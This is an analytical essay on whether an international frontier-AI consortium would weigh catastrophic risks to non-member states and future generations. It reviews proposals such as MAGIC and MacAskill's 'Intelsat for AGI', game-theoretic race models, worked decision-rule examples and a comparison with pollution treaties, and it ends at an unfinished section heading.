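# Would an International AI Consortium Weigh the Risks It Imposes on Outsiders and Future Generations?

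## What would it mean for an AI consortium to internalize a risk?

An international AI consortium is a group of states that jointly owns or directs a project to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Most proposals for such a body respond to the problem of racing. Companies and countries that compete to build more capable systems have a reason to skimp on safety, because a rival may overtake any developer that pauses to check that its systems are safe. States that pooled their efforts and kept everyone else from developing frontier AI would escape much of that pressure. Formal models of AI races also suggest that a developer without rivals would take full care, since it would itself suffer any catastrophe it caused.

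That conclusion depends on the developer bearing all the harm from a catastrophe. A consortium would take risks with a technology whose failures could reach every country and later generation, but its member governments answer to their own citizens. Whether those governments would weigh the harm to everyone else is a question about externalities.

### Externalities, and who bears them

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people whom the decision-maker does not count. Suppose a household in a terrace of ten houses wants a wood stove. The stove would save it €500 a year in heating, but each year there would be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire that destroys the whole terrace. Each house is worth €200,000, and nobody has insurance. The household's own expected loss is €200 a year, so it expects to be €300 a year better off and buys the stove. Its nine neighbours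 gain nothing and together face an expected loss of €1,800 a year. Across all ten houses, the stove saves €500 a year and causes an expected loss of €2,000.

An actor internalizes a cost to others when it gives that cost the same weight as a cost to itself. The household would internalize the fire risk if it treated all ten houses as its own. It might do so because it cared about its neighbours, because it had bought the whole terrace, or because a court would make it pay for damage to the other nine houses. Even without any of these motives, it has some reason to sweep the chimney because its own home would burn too, and in that sense it already internalizes a tenth of the risk. A consortium would be in much the same position because its members live in the world they put at risk, so the dispute is over how much of the danger they would take into account.

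The people affected fall into three groups. Citizens of member states can vote out a government that risks their lives. Outsiders, people now alive in non-member states, have no such vote, though their governments can bargain, protest or make trouble. Future generations, people not yet born when the decision is made, can do none of these things, and they include the descendants of member states' own citizens. If every state joined the consortium, there would be no outsiders, but future generations would still have no representation.

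### Danger thresholds and pauses

A danger threshold is a level of AI capability beyond which further development carries a serious chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows where it lies, so proposals use measurable stand-ins. In late 2026 OpenAI suggested a series of capability levels that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI would mark those levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

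A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to development, usually to let safety work catch up. Pausing delays the benefits of a more capable system, and a developer with rivals also loses ground to them. OpenAI acknowledged this loss of ground when it described its own September 2026 halt to training and evaluating its most capable models.

If the consortium had a monopoly, its members could wait without falling behind competitors. Waiting would still have other disadvantages, which the members would have to weigh against a danger they share with everyone else.

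### A single lawful developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully build advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but it usually means systems that match or outperform people at most kinds of work.) Signatory states would outlaw training runs elsewhere that exceeded a set amount of computation, and would require cloud-computing companies to block them. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Signatories would also deny advanced AI chips, their designs and the equipment to make them to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

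The facility would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. It would move slowly to more capable systems only after it had succeeded. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. *MAGIC* therefore includes an open-ended pause by design. A companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds that new development would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial for humanity.

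Any state could join, and the signatories would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical discoveries that cost almost nothing to pass on. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would especially suit developing countries, which have little influence over the large technology companies today and would probably suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI systems.

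If every state joined, the problem of outsiders would disappear. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but the route they think plausible starts with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development. These bans could later grow into a treaty. They also expect security concerns to limit who takes part in the most sensitive research, even if many states join the ban. So a consortium designed to be open to every state could still have few members in its early years, which may well be the dangerous ones.

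### Nine founding states

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, makes political feasibility his first requirement. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. He calls the plan a best guess and expects many details to be wrong.

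The founders would include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The other founders would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill picks for their place in the supply chain for advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join. China, Taiwan and any other state could buy in later as non-founding members. The United States would hold a majority of the votes, but major decisions would have to meet extra requirements. Non-members that gave up frontier training would receive a small share of the equity.

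Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times the one in *MAGIC*, and much of the difference is presumably due to the growth in training runs between the two proposals.

MacAskill wants the monopoly chiefly so that the project can pause development. He expects a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, and he thinks that pauses of only a few months would be very valuable then. To secure a decisive lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which he says he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. The consortium would be making that tradeoff for people in every country, who would live with the consequences. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026)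 describes a related idea that would involve other countries earlier. It proposes a convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed defined capability thresholds, and would call other nations together to draft treaties.

MacAskill calls the list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that nothing broader may be feasible and that the likely alternative is one country deciding alone. He also wants non-members to benefit, partly for fairness and partly to give them less reason to steal the project's models or to race it while cutting corners on safety. The second motive can make a consortium consider outsiders even without goodwill, but it is weaker for countries that could cause less trouble. A consortium has to keep a state with spies, chips and engineers content. It can more easily overlook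 a poor state with none of these, or people who do not yet exist and so cannot threaten it.

On paper, both designs aim to benefit everyone. MacAskill's draft gives the project the purpose of developing advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". But a stated purpose is weak evidence of how members would behave when a vote is close, and it matters more who decides how much risk is too much. The draft treaty defines a safe model as one that has been extensively tested to minimise the risk of losing control of it. It sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, and it leaves the project's scaling policy to a later agreement among those who hold the votes. *MAGIC* sets a much higher bar by demanding provable safety, which, taken literally, would allow almost no risk. Someone would still have to judge whether a proof is good enough, and that decision would also fall to the consortium or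 the leaders behind it.

### How much of the world the founders represent

MacAskill's nine founding countries make a useful test case because their size is known. They have roughly 770 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 9%, according to United Nations estimates for 2025. They produce roughly $51 trillion of the world's output of about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, or about 44%, according to International Monetary Fund figures for the same year. Adjusting for price differences between countries lowers their share of output to a little under 30%. The United States alone accounts for about 4% of world population and 26% of output at market rates. All these figures are rounded and shift slightly with each revision.

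If a catastrophe killed people at the same rate everywhere, about 9% of the victims would live in member countries, while if it destroyed the same fraction of every economy, members would bear about 44% of the economic loss. A member government would therefore internalize much more of the harm if it measured economic damage than if it counted deaths worldwide. Neither figure includes future generations, and counting them would make the members' share smaller still.

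### What exists so far

As far as public reporting shows, no group of states was jointly developing frontier AI in early December 2026. The closest approach is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December to pool public computing power and private investment in a shared research laboratory, according to the French presidency's notice *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). A consortium of the participating states would be the laboratory's shareholder, so the legal form is close to the one we are considering.

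EFAI, however, is much smaller in scale. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* puts the resources for its first phase at just over €1 billion, of which private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. EFAI's founders had yet to set up its legal entities at the launch. They plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027 and claim no monopoly.

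Other international agreements of 2026 stop well short of joint development. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November on protecting AI supply chains ("SI", for super intelligence, is VOA's term for AI). Four of the nine partners (the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia) are also on MacAskill's list, so part of his coalition already cooperates on chips. In the same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement and that Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

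Support for a common stopping point exists elsewhere. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia among the signatories, and notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

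### The question in exact form

There is no consortium to observe, so the question must be precise enough to study using models, published plans and the record of governments. A party's acceptable risk level is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still go ahead. For the household with the stove, that level is a 0.25% chance of fire a year, the point at which its expected loss of €500 equals its saving. For the terrace as a whole, it is 0.025%. At any risk between those two levels, the household would go ahead even though the ten households, counted together, would refuse.

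A decision-maker that counts everyone can still accept some risk. The households on the terrace would accept a safe enough stove, and the world might accept some danger for the sake of cures and wealth. A decision-maker that leaves people out can be too cautious as well as too reckless. If the stove warmed all ten houses, a household that counted only its own savings might turn down a stove that the ten households together would want. A consortium whose discoveries mostly helped outsiders could make the same mistake. Whether it takes too much risk or too little depends on how the gains and losses divide between members and everyone else.

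The question is then whether a consortium at a danger threshold, with no rival close behind it, would accept a higher probability of catastrophe than everyone affected would accept if outsiders and future generations counted equally with the members' own citizens.

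## What do models of an AI race assume about a developer without rivals?

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model mainly concerns how competition makes developers reckless, but it also yields a simple argument for a sole developer, meaning one with no rival close enough to affect its decisions. We can identify that argument's assumptions by working through the algebra with several teams and then removing the rivals.

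### A race between equals

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. Skimping on safety helps a team little when µ is large, because capability then decides most races, but it can easily turn a loser into a winner when µ is small.

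The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s in both cases and the team gains e from being the one that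 built it. The cut therefore brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. That costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If µ is at least en, the formula gives a value of 1 or more, and every team chooses total safety.

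When enmity e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five. If enmity stays at 1 and all the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that less enmity always helps and that fewer teams usually do, and they recommend encouraging teams to merge.

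### Taking the rivals away

A lone team is certain to win, so cutting safety by ε gains it nothing and lowers its expected payoff by ε. That payoff is just s, so the team chooses s = 1. The formula doesn't apply when n = 1, because its derivation relies on the extra chance of winning, ε/µ. With n = 1 and e = 1, it gives the correct s = 1 when µ = 1, but it gives s = 0.5 when µ = 0.5, which would mean that a team with no rivals accepts a 50% risk of disaster for no benefit.

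A developer can behave this way even if it has rivals. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of at least e is enough for full care. This condition is demanding at maximum enmity, when the lead must be as large as the whole advantage a team could gain by abandoning every precaution. MacAskill wants his "Intelsat for AGI" to have this kind of lead.

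The lone team's caution follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. In the model, safety's only drawback is that it worsens a team's position in the race, and a lone team is not in a race. It can have total safety without waiting longer for its AI or getting a less useful one. It will therefore choose total safety if it prefers success to disaster by any margin, whether or not it cares about anyone else. Even a team with e = 1, which considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, would choose total safety if it had no rivals.

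This model leaves out harm to third parties, since all the payoffs belong to the competing teams. If we added outsiders and future generations by making the disaster a thousand times worse, a lone team would choose s = 1 whether or not it counted them. The model therefore gives no reason to think that a monopoly would take harm to others into account. It shows only that a monopoly would avoid the harm if it gave up nothing by doing so.

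The result changes if safety has even a small downside for the developer, because its choice can then depend on whose losses it counts. Suppose a lone team has made its system 99% safe, and the last percentage point would take several more years. The team considers that delay as bad as losing 2% of the prize. Waiting would raise its chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth 1% of the prize, so it launches. Now suppose a disaster would also do other people harm equal to ten times the value of the prize. If the team counted that harm, the last percentage point would be worth 11% of the prize, and the team would wait.

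### Disasters that hit every racer

Later models describe the race in more detail, but they also generally count a disaster only as a loss to the competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology advances randomly through three levels. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version that its knowledge allows. More capable versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The winner receives 0 and the loser −e, and each state loses 1 if a disaster occurs.

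Stafford and colleagues say in their introduction that technological arms races can endanger the citizens of neutral countries. But neutral countries have no payoffs in their model, so harm to them cannot affect anyone's decision.

The model does not include a merger, but it does show that whenever enmity between competitors affects the risk of disaster, more enmity means more risk. Stafford and colleagues think it unlikely, for example, that the United Kingdom would cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon. Merging two competitors would remove the enmity altogether, and the merged state, like any state without a rival, could wait until it reached the third level and then deploy without danger. The payoffs don't penalize this delay, so the lone developer again loses nothing by being safe.

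Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when each of two players would deploy AGI if the winner took most or all of the prize. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of ruin to each player, and I the investment needed to deploy. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
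- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when going first has a higher expected payoff than going second. The expected damage from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), the players deploy as soon as V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Tan calls the range in which they deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

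Stafford and colleagues reach a less bleak result. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, a state risks disaster each time it deploys the most capable version it can build. If the chance of disaster is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state gambles before mastering the technology. Tan's comparison assumes that if one player holds back, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of ruin, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model the rival may wait too. The cancellation therefore depends on the belief that someone else will take the risk anyway, and a sole developer has no grounds for that belief.

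### When caution has a price

Tan considers a player whose rival is far behind. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader has in effect a monopoly and can return to an ordinary cost-benefit test, deploying if its own expected gain exceeds its own expected loss. Tan compares this with the choice of a social planner, who adds up both players' payoffs and so counts the loss from ruin twice.

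An example with invented numbers shows the gap between the two tests. Suppose the investment is 1, each player's loss from ruin is 100, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. Two racing players would deploy if the prize were worth more than about 1.1. A monopolist would require a prize above 12.2, and the planner one above 23.3. At a prize of 15, the monopolist expects to gain 2.5 by deploying, while the other player expects to lose 10. The leader is far more careful without a race, but it still deploys at an expected combined loss of 7.5.

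Tan likewise concludes from the algebra that even a developer that fully accounts for its own possible ruin deploys too early. Tan's planner counts only the two players. Each additional country that stood to lose 100 and gain nothing would raise the planner's threshold in this example by about 11 and leave the monopolist's unchanged.

The monopolist's test may make a lone developer look hastier than it would be. The test compares deploying now with never deploying, but a patient developer would also consider deploying later. Tan assumes that more time spent on safety research makes the system safer, so waiting has value, but leaves the best time to deploy for future work. How long a monopolist would wait then depends on what it would lose by delaying.

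*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at a steady pace until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology earns more profit, but developing it raises the hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they can go on earning from what they have built.

Fudenberg and Koh represent a monopolist as a firm whose rival has made no progress. It keeps developing the technology as long as the percentage increase in profit from a little more work exceeds the chance that this work will end its profits. For example, it would continue if another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 2% and carried a 1% chance of ending them. When competing firms can see each other stop, at least one of them goes at least as far as the monopolist would in every equilibrium.

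A monopolist may be safer than competing firms and still run a large risk of disaster. With one set of values from the range that Fudenberg and Koh use for their graphs, their equations imply that the monopolist stops only when its total risk of disaster has reached about 44%, while two competing firms could continue until the risk reached about 78%. These values are meant to show the shape of the curves, so neither percentage is an estimate for real AI. Fudenberg and Koh give human extinction through loss of control as one of the starkest examples of such a disaster, but the monopolist in their model weighs the loss of its own future profits.

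Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also assume that safety slows development, because firms must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Competition shifts resources towards speed. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win. A single firm would not face that pressure, but it would still have to decide how long to delay AGI to make it safer.

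The case for merging is therefore more qualified here than in the 2013 model. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk of doom, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors it can also make the result safer, because firms can put more into safety as well. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. MacAskill's proposal is similar, with its ban on rival training runs and its larger budget.

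### Merging some of the racers

A consortium might absorb several developers and still face a strong competitor. The founding members MacAskill proposes, for instance, do not include China. In some models, a partial merger like this makes the world safer, and in others it does not.

In the version of the 2013 model where nobody knows any team's capability, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50% when e and µ are both 1. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds the opposite, that having fewer players raises the risk. His players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but if the least restrained player crosses an unknown threshold, a catastrophe follows and every player loses 1. In one of Polborn's numerical examples, where winning is worth 0.1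 and small advantages greatly affect who wins, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 32% with five players and about 42% with two.

Polborn's explanation is that a small advantage is less likely to win the contest when there are many opponents, while the player's own loss in a catastrophe stays the same. In his words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The result holds as long as players would refuse a 50–50 gamble between winning the contest and setting off the catastrophe. His remark also shows that a player in the model weighs its own death but not the number of other people who would die with it.

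In his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, risk rises with the number of firms, so the effect of a partial merger depends on how one models the race. A consortium that united one bloc against another could not be sure it had made the race safer.

The models give more similar results for a complete merger. Polborn says that a single developer would choose a safer level of development than competitors would. In his equations, the single developer takes no risk at all. This again follows from the assumptions, because a lone developer has no contest to win and loses nothing directly by holding back, so it has nothing to gain by taking a risk.

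A single developer can also emerge in two ways, with different results in Tan's equations. If both players merge and the new body counts the losses of each, it follows the planner's rule and, in the example above, waits for a prize of 23.3. If one player shuts the other out, it counts only its own losses and deploys at 12.2. An AI consortium would do some of each. It would count losses to its members' citizens and prevent everyone else from competing, but outsiders would be just as exposed to its mistakes.

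## How does leaving people out change the risk a consortium accepts?

We can use a simple decision rule to illustrate how far the risk acceptable to a consortium that counted only its own members would differ from the risk acceptable to everyone affected. The numbers are invented, and the rule does not come from a published model. The closest published counterpart is Tan's comparison between a lone leader and a planner who counts both players' losses.

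### When to go ahead

Suppose the consortium has reached a danger threshold and must either deploy a system or give it up. If the system works, the world gains B. With probability p it causes a catastrophe instead, and the world loses L. A decision-maker that counted everyone equally would go ahead if the expected gain exceeded the expected loss:

(1 − p)B > pL, which is the same as p/(1 − p) < B/L.

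The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of catastrophe. If B = 1 and L = 9, the odds must be below 1 to 9, so the world's limit is a 10% risk.

Now suppose the members receive a share b of the benefits and bear a share l of the losses. If they ignore everyone else, they go ahead when (1 − p)bB > plL, or:

p/(1 − p) < (b/l) × (B/L).

The members' limit on the odds is the world's limit multiplied by b/l, their share of the benefits divided by their share of the losses. If they receive 80% of the benefits and bear 20% of the losses, the ratio is 4 and they accept a risk of up to 30.8%. At a risk of 25%, they expect to gain 0.15 by deploying, while everyone else expects to lose 1.65. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, describes this kind of imbalance as common, since new technologies often bring "private benefits and broadly distributed risks".

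The formula does not include the number of members. Suppose MacAskill's nine founding states received benefits in proportion to their 44% of world output. If a catastrophe damaged every economy by the same proportion, they would bear 44% of the losses too. Their ratio would be 1, and they would make the same choice as the whole world despite leaving out nine people in ten. If only deaths mattered and these were spread evenly across the world's population, they would bear about 9% of the losses. Their ratio would then be between 4.5 and 5, and they would accept a risk of up to about one in three.

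The members might also care somewhat about outsiders. If they gave outsiders half the weight of their own citizens, they would add half of the outsiders' share to their own on both sides of the comparison. This would lower their limit from 30.8% to 14.3%, most of the way to the world's limit. Even a tenth of the weight would lower it to 24.6%.

| What the decision-maker counts | Share of benefits | Share of losses | Ratio | Highest acceptable risk |
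|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Members only, with large benefits | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 30.8% |
| The same members, with outsiders at half weight | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| Members only, with small benefits | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.3% |

In the last row, the consortium is too cautious. At a risk of 7%, the world would expect to gain by going ahead, but the members would refuse because most of the benefits would go to others. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes a related case, in which a household that can veto AI development may want to do so because AI might make the economy larger but leave the household with a smaller share. The household would avoid this danger if it could buy the stakes in AI companies that ordinary investors cannot buy today.

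Tan considers too much caution the safer mistake, because people can recover gains they have only postponed, while ruin is permanent. The argument is less convincing if the benefits include cures, since some patients would die waiting.

A 10% limit would be far higher than those used in other industries. For accidents that would kill 1,000 people, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. It also finds that few regulators appear to have set their limits through systematic cost-benefit analysis. Our example gives 10% only because we assumed a loss nine times the benefit. If the loss were much larger, all the limits would be lower, but leaving people out would still matter. When risks are very small, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so a ratio of 4 would turn a limit of one in a million into four in a million.

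### Adding future generations

So far, L has covered only people now alive. Suppose counting future generations makes the loss ten times larger, so L = 90. The world's limit then falls to 1.1%. Members who count only themselves would still accept a 30.8% risk, because their own gains and losses have not changed. Even a consortium of everyone now alive would accept a 10% risk if it ignored future people.

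This calculation assumes that going ahead brings future people no extra benefit. That would be roughly true if refusing now only delayed the technology, because a later generation could develop it safely. If refusing meant losing the technology for good, future people would lose its benefits too. If those benefits also made B ten times larger, the world's limit would return to 10%. So the case for much greater caution depends partly on whether the world could try again later.

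### When to pause

A consortium could also pause and deploy later. Suppose a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by d and costs the world D in delayed benefits. Each bit of probability that moves from catastrophe to success gains the world B and spares it L. If deployment will follow in any case, the world should therefore pause when:

d(B + L) > D.

The members count only their shares, bB and lL. If the delay costs them a share b of D, they pause when:

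d(B + L × l/b) > D.

If D = 0.3, a delay loses 30% of the benefits. The world as a whole would pause if that cut the risk by more than 3 percentage points. Members who receive 80% of the benefits and bear 20% of the losses would pause only if it cut the risk by more than 9.2 points.

If the risk is now 15% and a pause would lower it to 6%, the members would deploy immediately, because a 9-point cut is slightly too small to justify waiting for them. A decision-maker that counted everyone would never deploy at 15%, but would be willing to pause and then deploy at 6%. So the members would skip a pause that would turn an expected loss for the world into an expected gain.

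*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how delay might reduce risk. Three AI labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they slow down, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives. The calculations start from an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

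When the labs race for a commercial prize, they go at this full speed. If arriving early no longer improves a lab's chance of the prize, the takeoff lasts 55 months and the risk falls to 12%. Each lab still keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds, which in our terms is a benefit-to-loss ratio of 3. If the labs follow a shared rule that counts the losses of all three, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Gan points out that even this rule omits losses beyond the labs' own stakes, so a consortium could follow it and still ignore outsiders.

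Much of the gain from slowing down can come early. In Gan's scenario, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months cuts the risk from 75% to 47%. In our example, that 28-point cut would justify the delay for both the world and the members, even if it sacrificed 30% of the benefits. They would be more likely to disagree later, when another year of work would reduce the risk less. A consortium that ignored outsiders might therefore pause willingly but resume too soon.

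Delay can also increase the risk. In Gan's model, each increase in capability adds some of the risk, and the rest builds up every month a dangerous system is in use. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would only prolong the exposure. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that the effect of a complete pause depends on when it starts and how much computing power goes to safety research during it. If d is zero or negative, neither the world nor the members have a reason to pause on these grounds.

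### Testing the assumptions

The decision rule is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 900 as equivalent to a certain loss of 9. A more cautious decision-maker would give the catastrophe extra weight. If everyone doubled the weight they gave it, the world's limit would fall to 5.3% and the members' to 18.2%, but the members would still accept odds of catastrophe four times as high as the world would. Caution could even widen the gap, because people have more reason to fear losing nearly everything than losing a small part of what they have. If a catastrophe ruined outsiders but did the members much less harm, a decision-maker that counted outsiders would have more reason to add weight than one that counted only members.

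The shares b and l are also unlikely to stay fixed, because they would differ from one kind of catastrophe to another and the members could change them. If the members in our main example built defences that halved their own losses and protected nobody else, their limit would rise from 30.8% to 47%, while the world's would rise only from 10% to 11%. If the members instead gave half of their benefits to outsiders, their limit would fall from 30.8% to 18.2%, even if the outsiders had no vote, because the members would have less to gain from taking the risk.

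Nobody will know the risk p exactly, but the members may learn more about it by waiting. Suppose p is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, and a pause costing 0.2 would reveal which figure is right without making the system safer. The members would go ahead if they had to decide now, because the average risk of 25% is below their limit. But they would do slightly better by waiting, because they could abandon the system if the risk turned out to be 45%. The world would also do better if they waited, and the same choice would then be best for both the members and the world. Uncertainty can therefore give a consortium a selfish reason to pause that the simpler formula leaves out.

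*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes the same point about restraint in general, explaining that holding back today preserves the option of stopping tomorrow if the technology proves too dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the dangers over time. By contrast, the economist Joshua Gans found that learning generally favours faster adoption when people learn by using the technology, according to Gan's (2026) summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A pause is thus more informative if researchers can discover the dangers in the laboratory than if the dangers appear only in use.

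Finally, the rule treats the member states as a single decision-maker. Suppose one leading member receives 60% of the world's benefits and bears 5% of its losses, while the other members together receive 20% and bear 15%. The combined shares are the same as before, but the leading member alone would accept a 57% risk and the others only 12.9%. The outcome would depend on whether the others could block deployment or the leading member could pay them to agree. Under MacAskill's plan, it would depend largely on whether deployment counted as one of the major decisions that the United States could not make with its majority alone.

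### A comparison with pollution treaties

Economists have studied a similar problem in agreements on cross-border pollution. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which a country benefits from its own emissions but suffers damage from every country's. Countries that sign an agreement choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, while each non-member chooses what is best for itself.

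A simple version has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that one of them cuts spares every country damage worth 1. Each further unit is more expensive to cut, and cutting k units costs a country k²/2 in total. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than the damage it would avoid for itself. In a coalition of three, each member cuts 3 units because it also counts the benefit to the other two. If all ten joined, each would cut 10 units, for a total of 100, compared with 10 if every country acted alone.

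Each of the ten countries would then have a net gain of 50 instead of 9.5. But a country that left while the others kept cooperating would receive 81.5, since it would still get most of the cleaner air at almost no expense. In a coalition of four, each member gains 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. With three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so three is the largest stable coalition.

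This free-riding explains why *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties could achieve little when many countries shared a resource. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) also found that only a few countries would cooperate unless payments persuaded more to join. Grabisch and colleagues say that in this early work, typically two or three countries cooperated.

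Actual environmental agreements are larger than the models predict, averaging 25 countries, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. One explanation is that treaties may require less of their members than the models assume. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that coalitions can be large, and grow over time, if members cooperate only in part.

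*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* contrasts the small-coalition theory with work by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, who argue that a treaty among all countries can hold. The results depend largely on what a country expects to happen if it leaves. Chander and Tulkens assume that the whole agreement would collapse. In the ten-country example, the payoff of a country that left would then fall from 50 to 9.5, so it would stay. The results of Barrett and of Carraro and Siniscalco depend on the remaining members continuing to cooperate.

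Countries are tempted to stay out of a pollution treaty because its members pay for restraint that also helps non-members. An AI consortium would give its members access to a valuable technology while non-members shared the danger, so more states would probably want to join. But the existing members might prefer to keep them out and divide the benefits among fewer countries, a temptation that also arises in climate engineering.

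A larger consortium would not necessarily be safer either. Grabisch and colleagues report that when countries differ, large pollution coalitions tend to be stable only if they include countries that benefit a great deal from emitting and suffer little damage, and these countries add little to the cuts. Under our decision rule, too, a new member's effect depends on its shares of the benefits and losses. If a state with 5% of the benefits and 30% of the losses joined the consortium in our main example and the members gave its interests full weight, their limit would fall from 30.8% to 15.9%. If the new member had 5% of the benefits but only 1% of the losses, the limit would rise slightly, to 31%.

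## Would the members' own survival be reason enough to stop?

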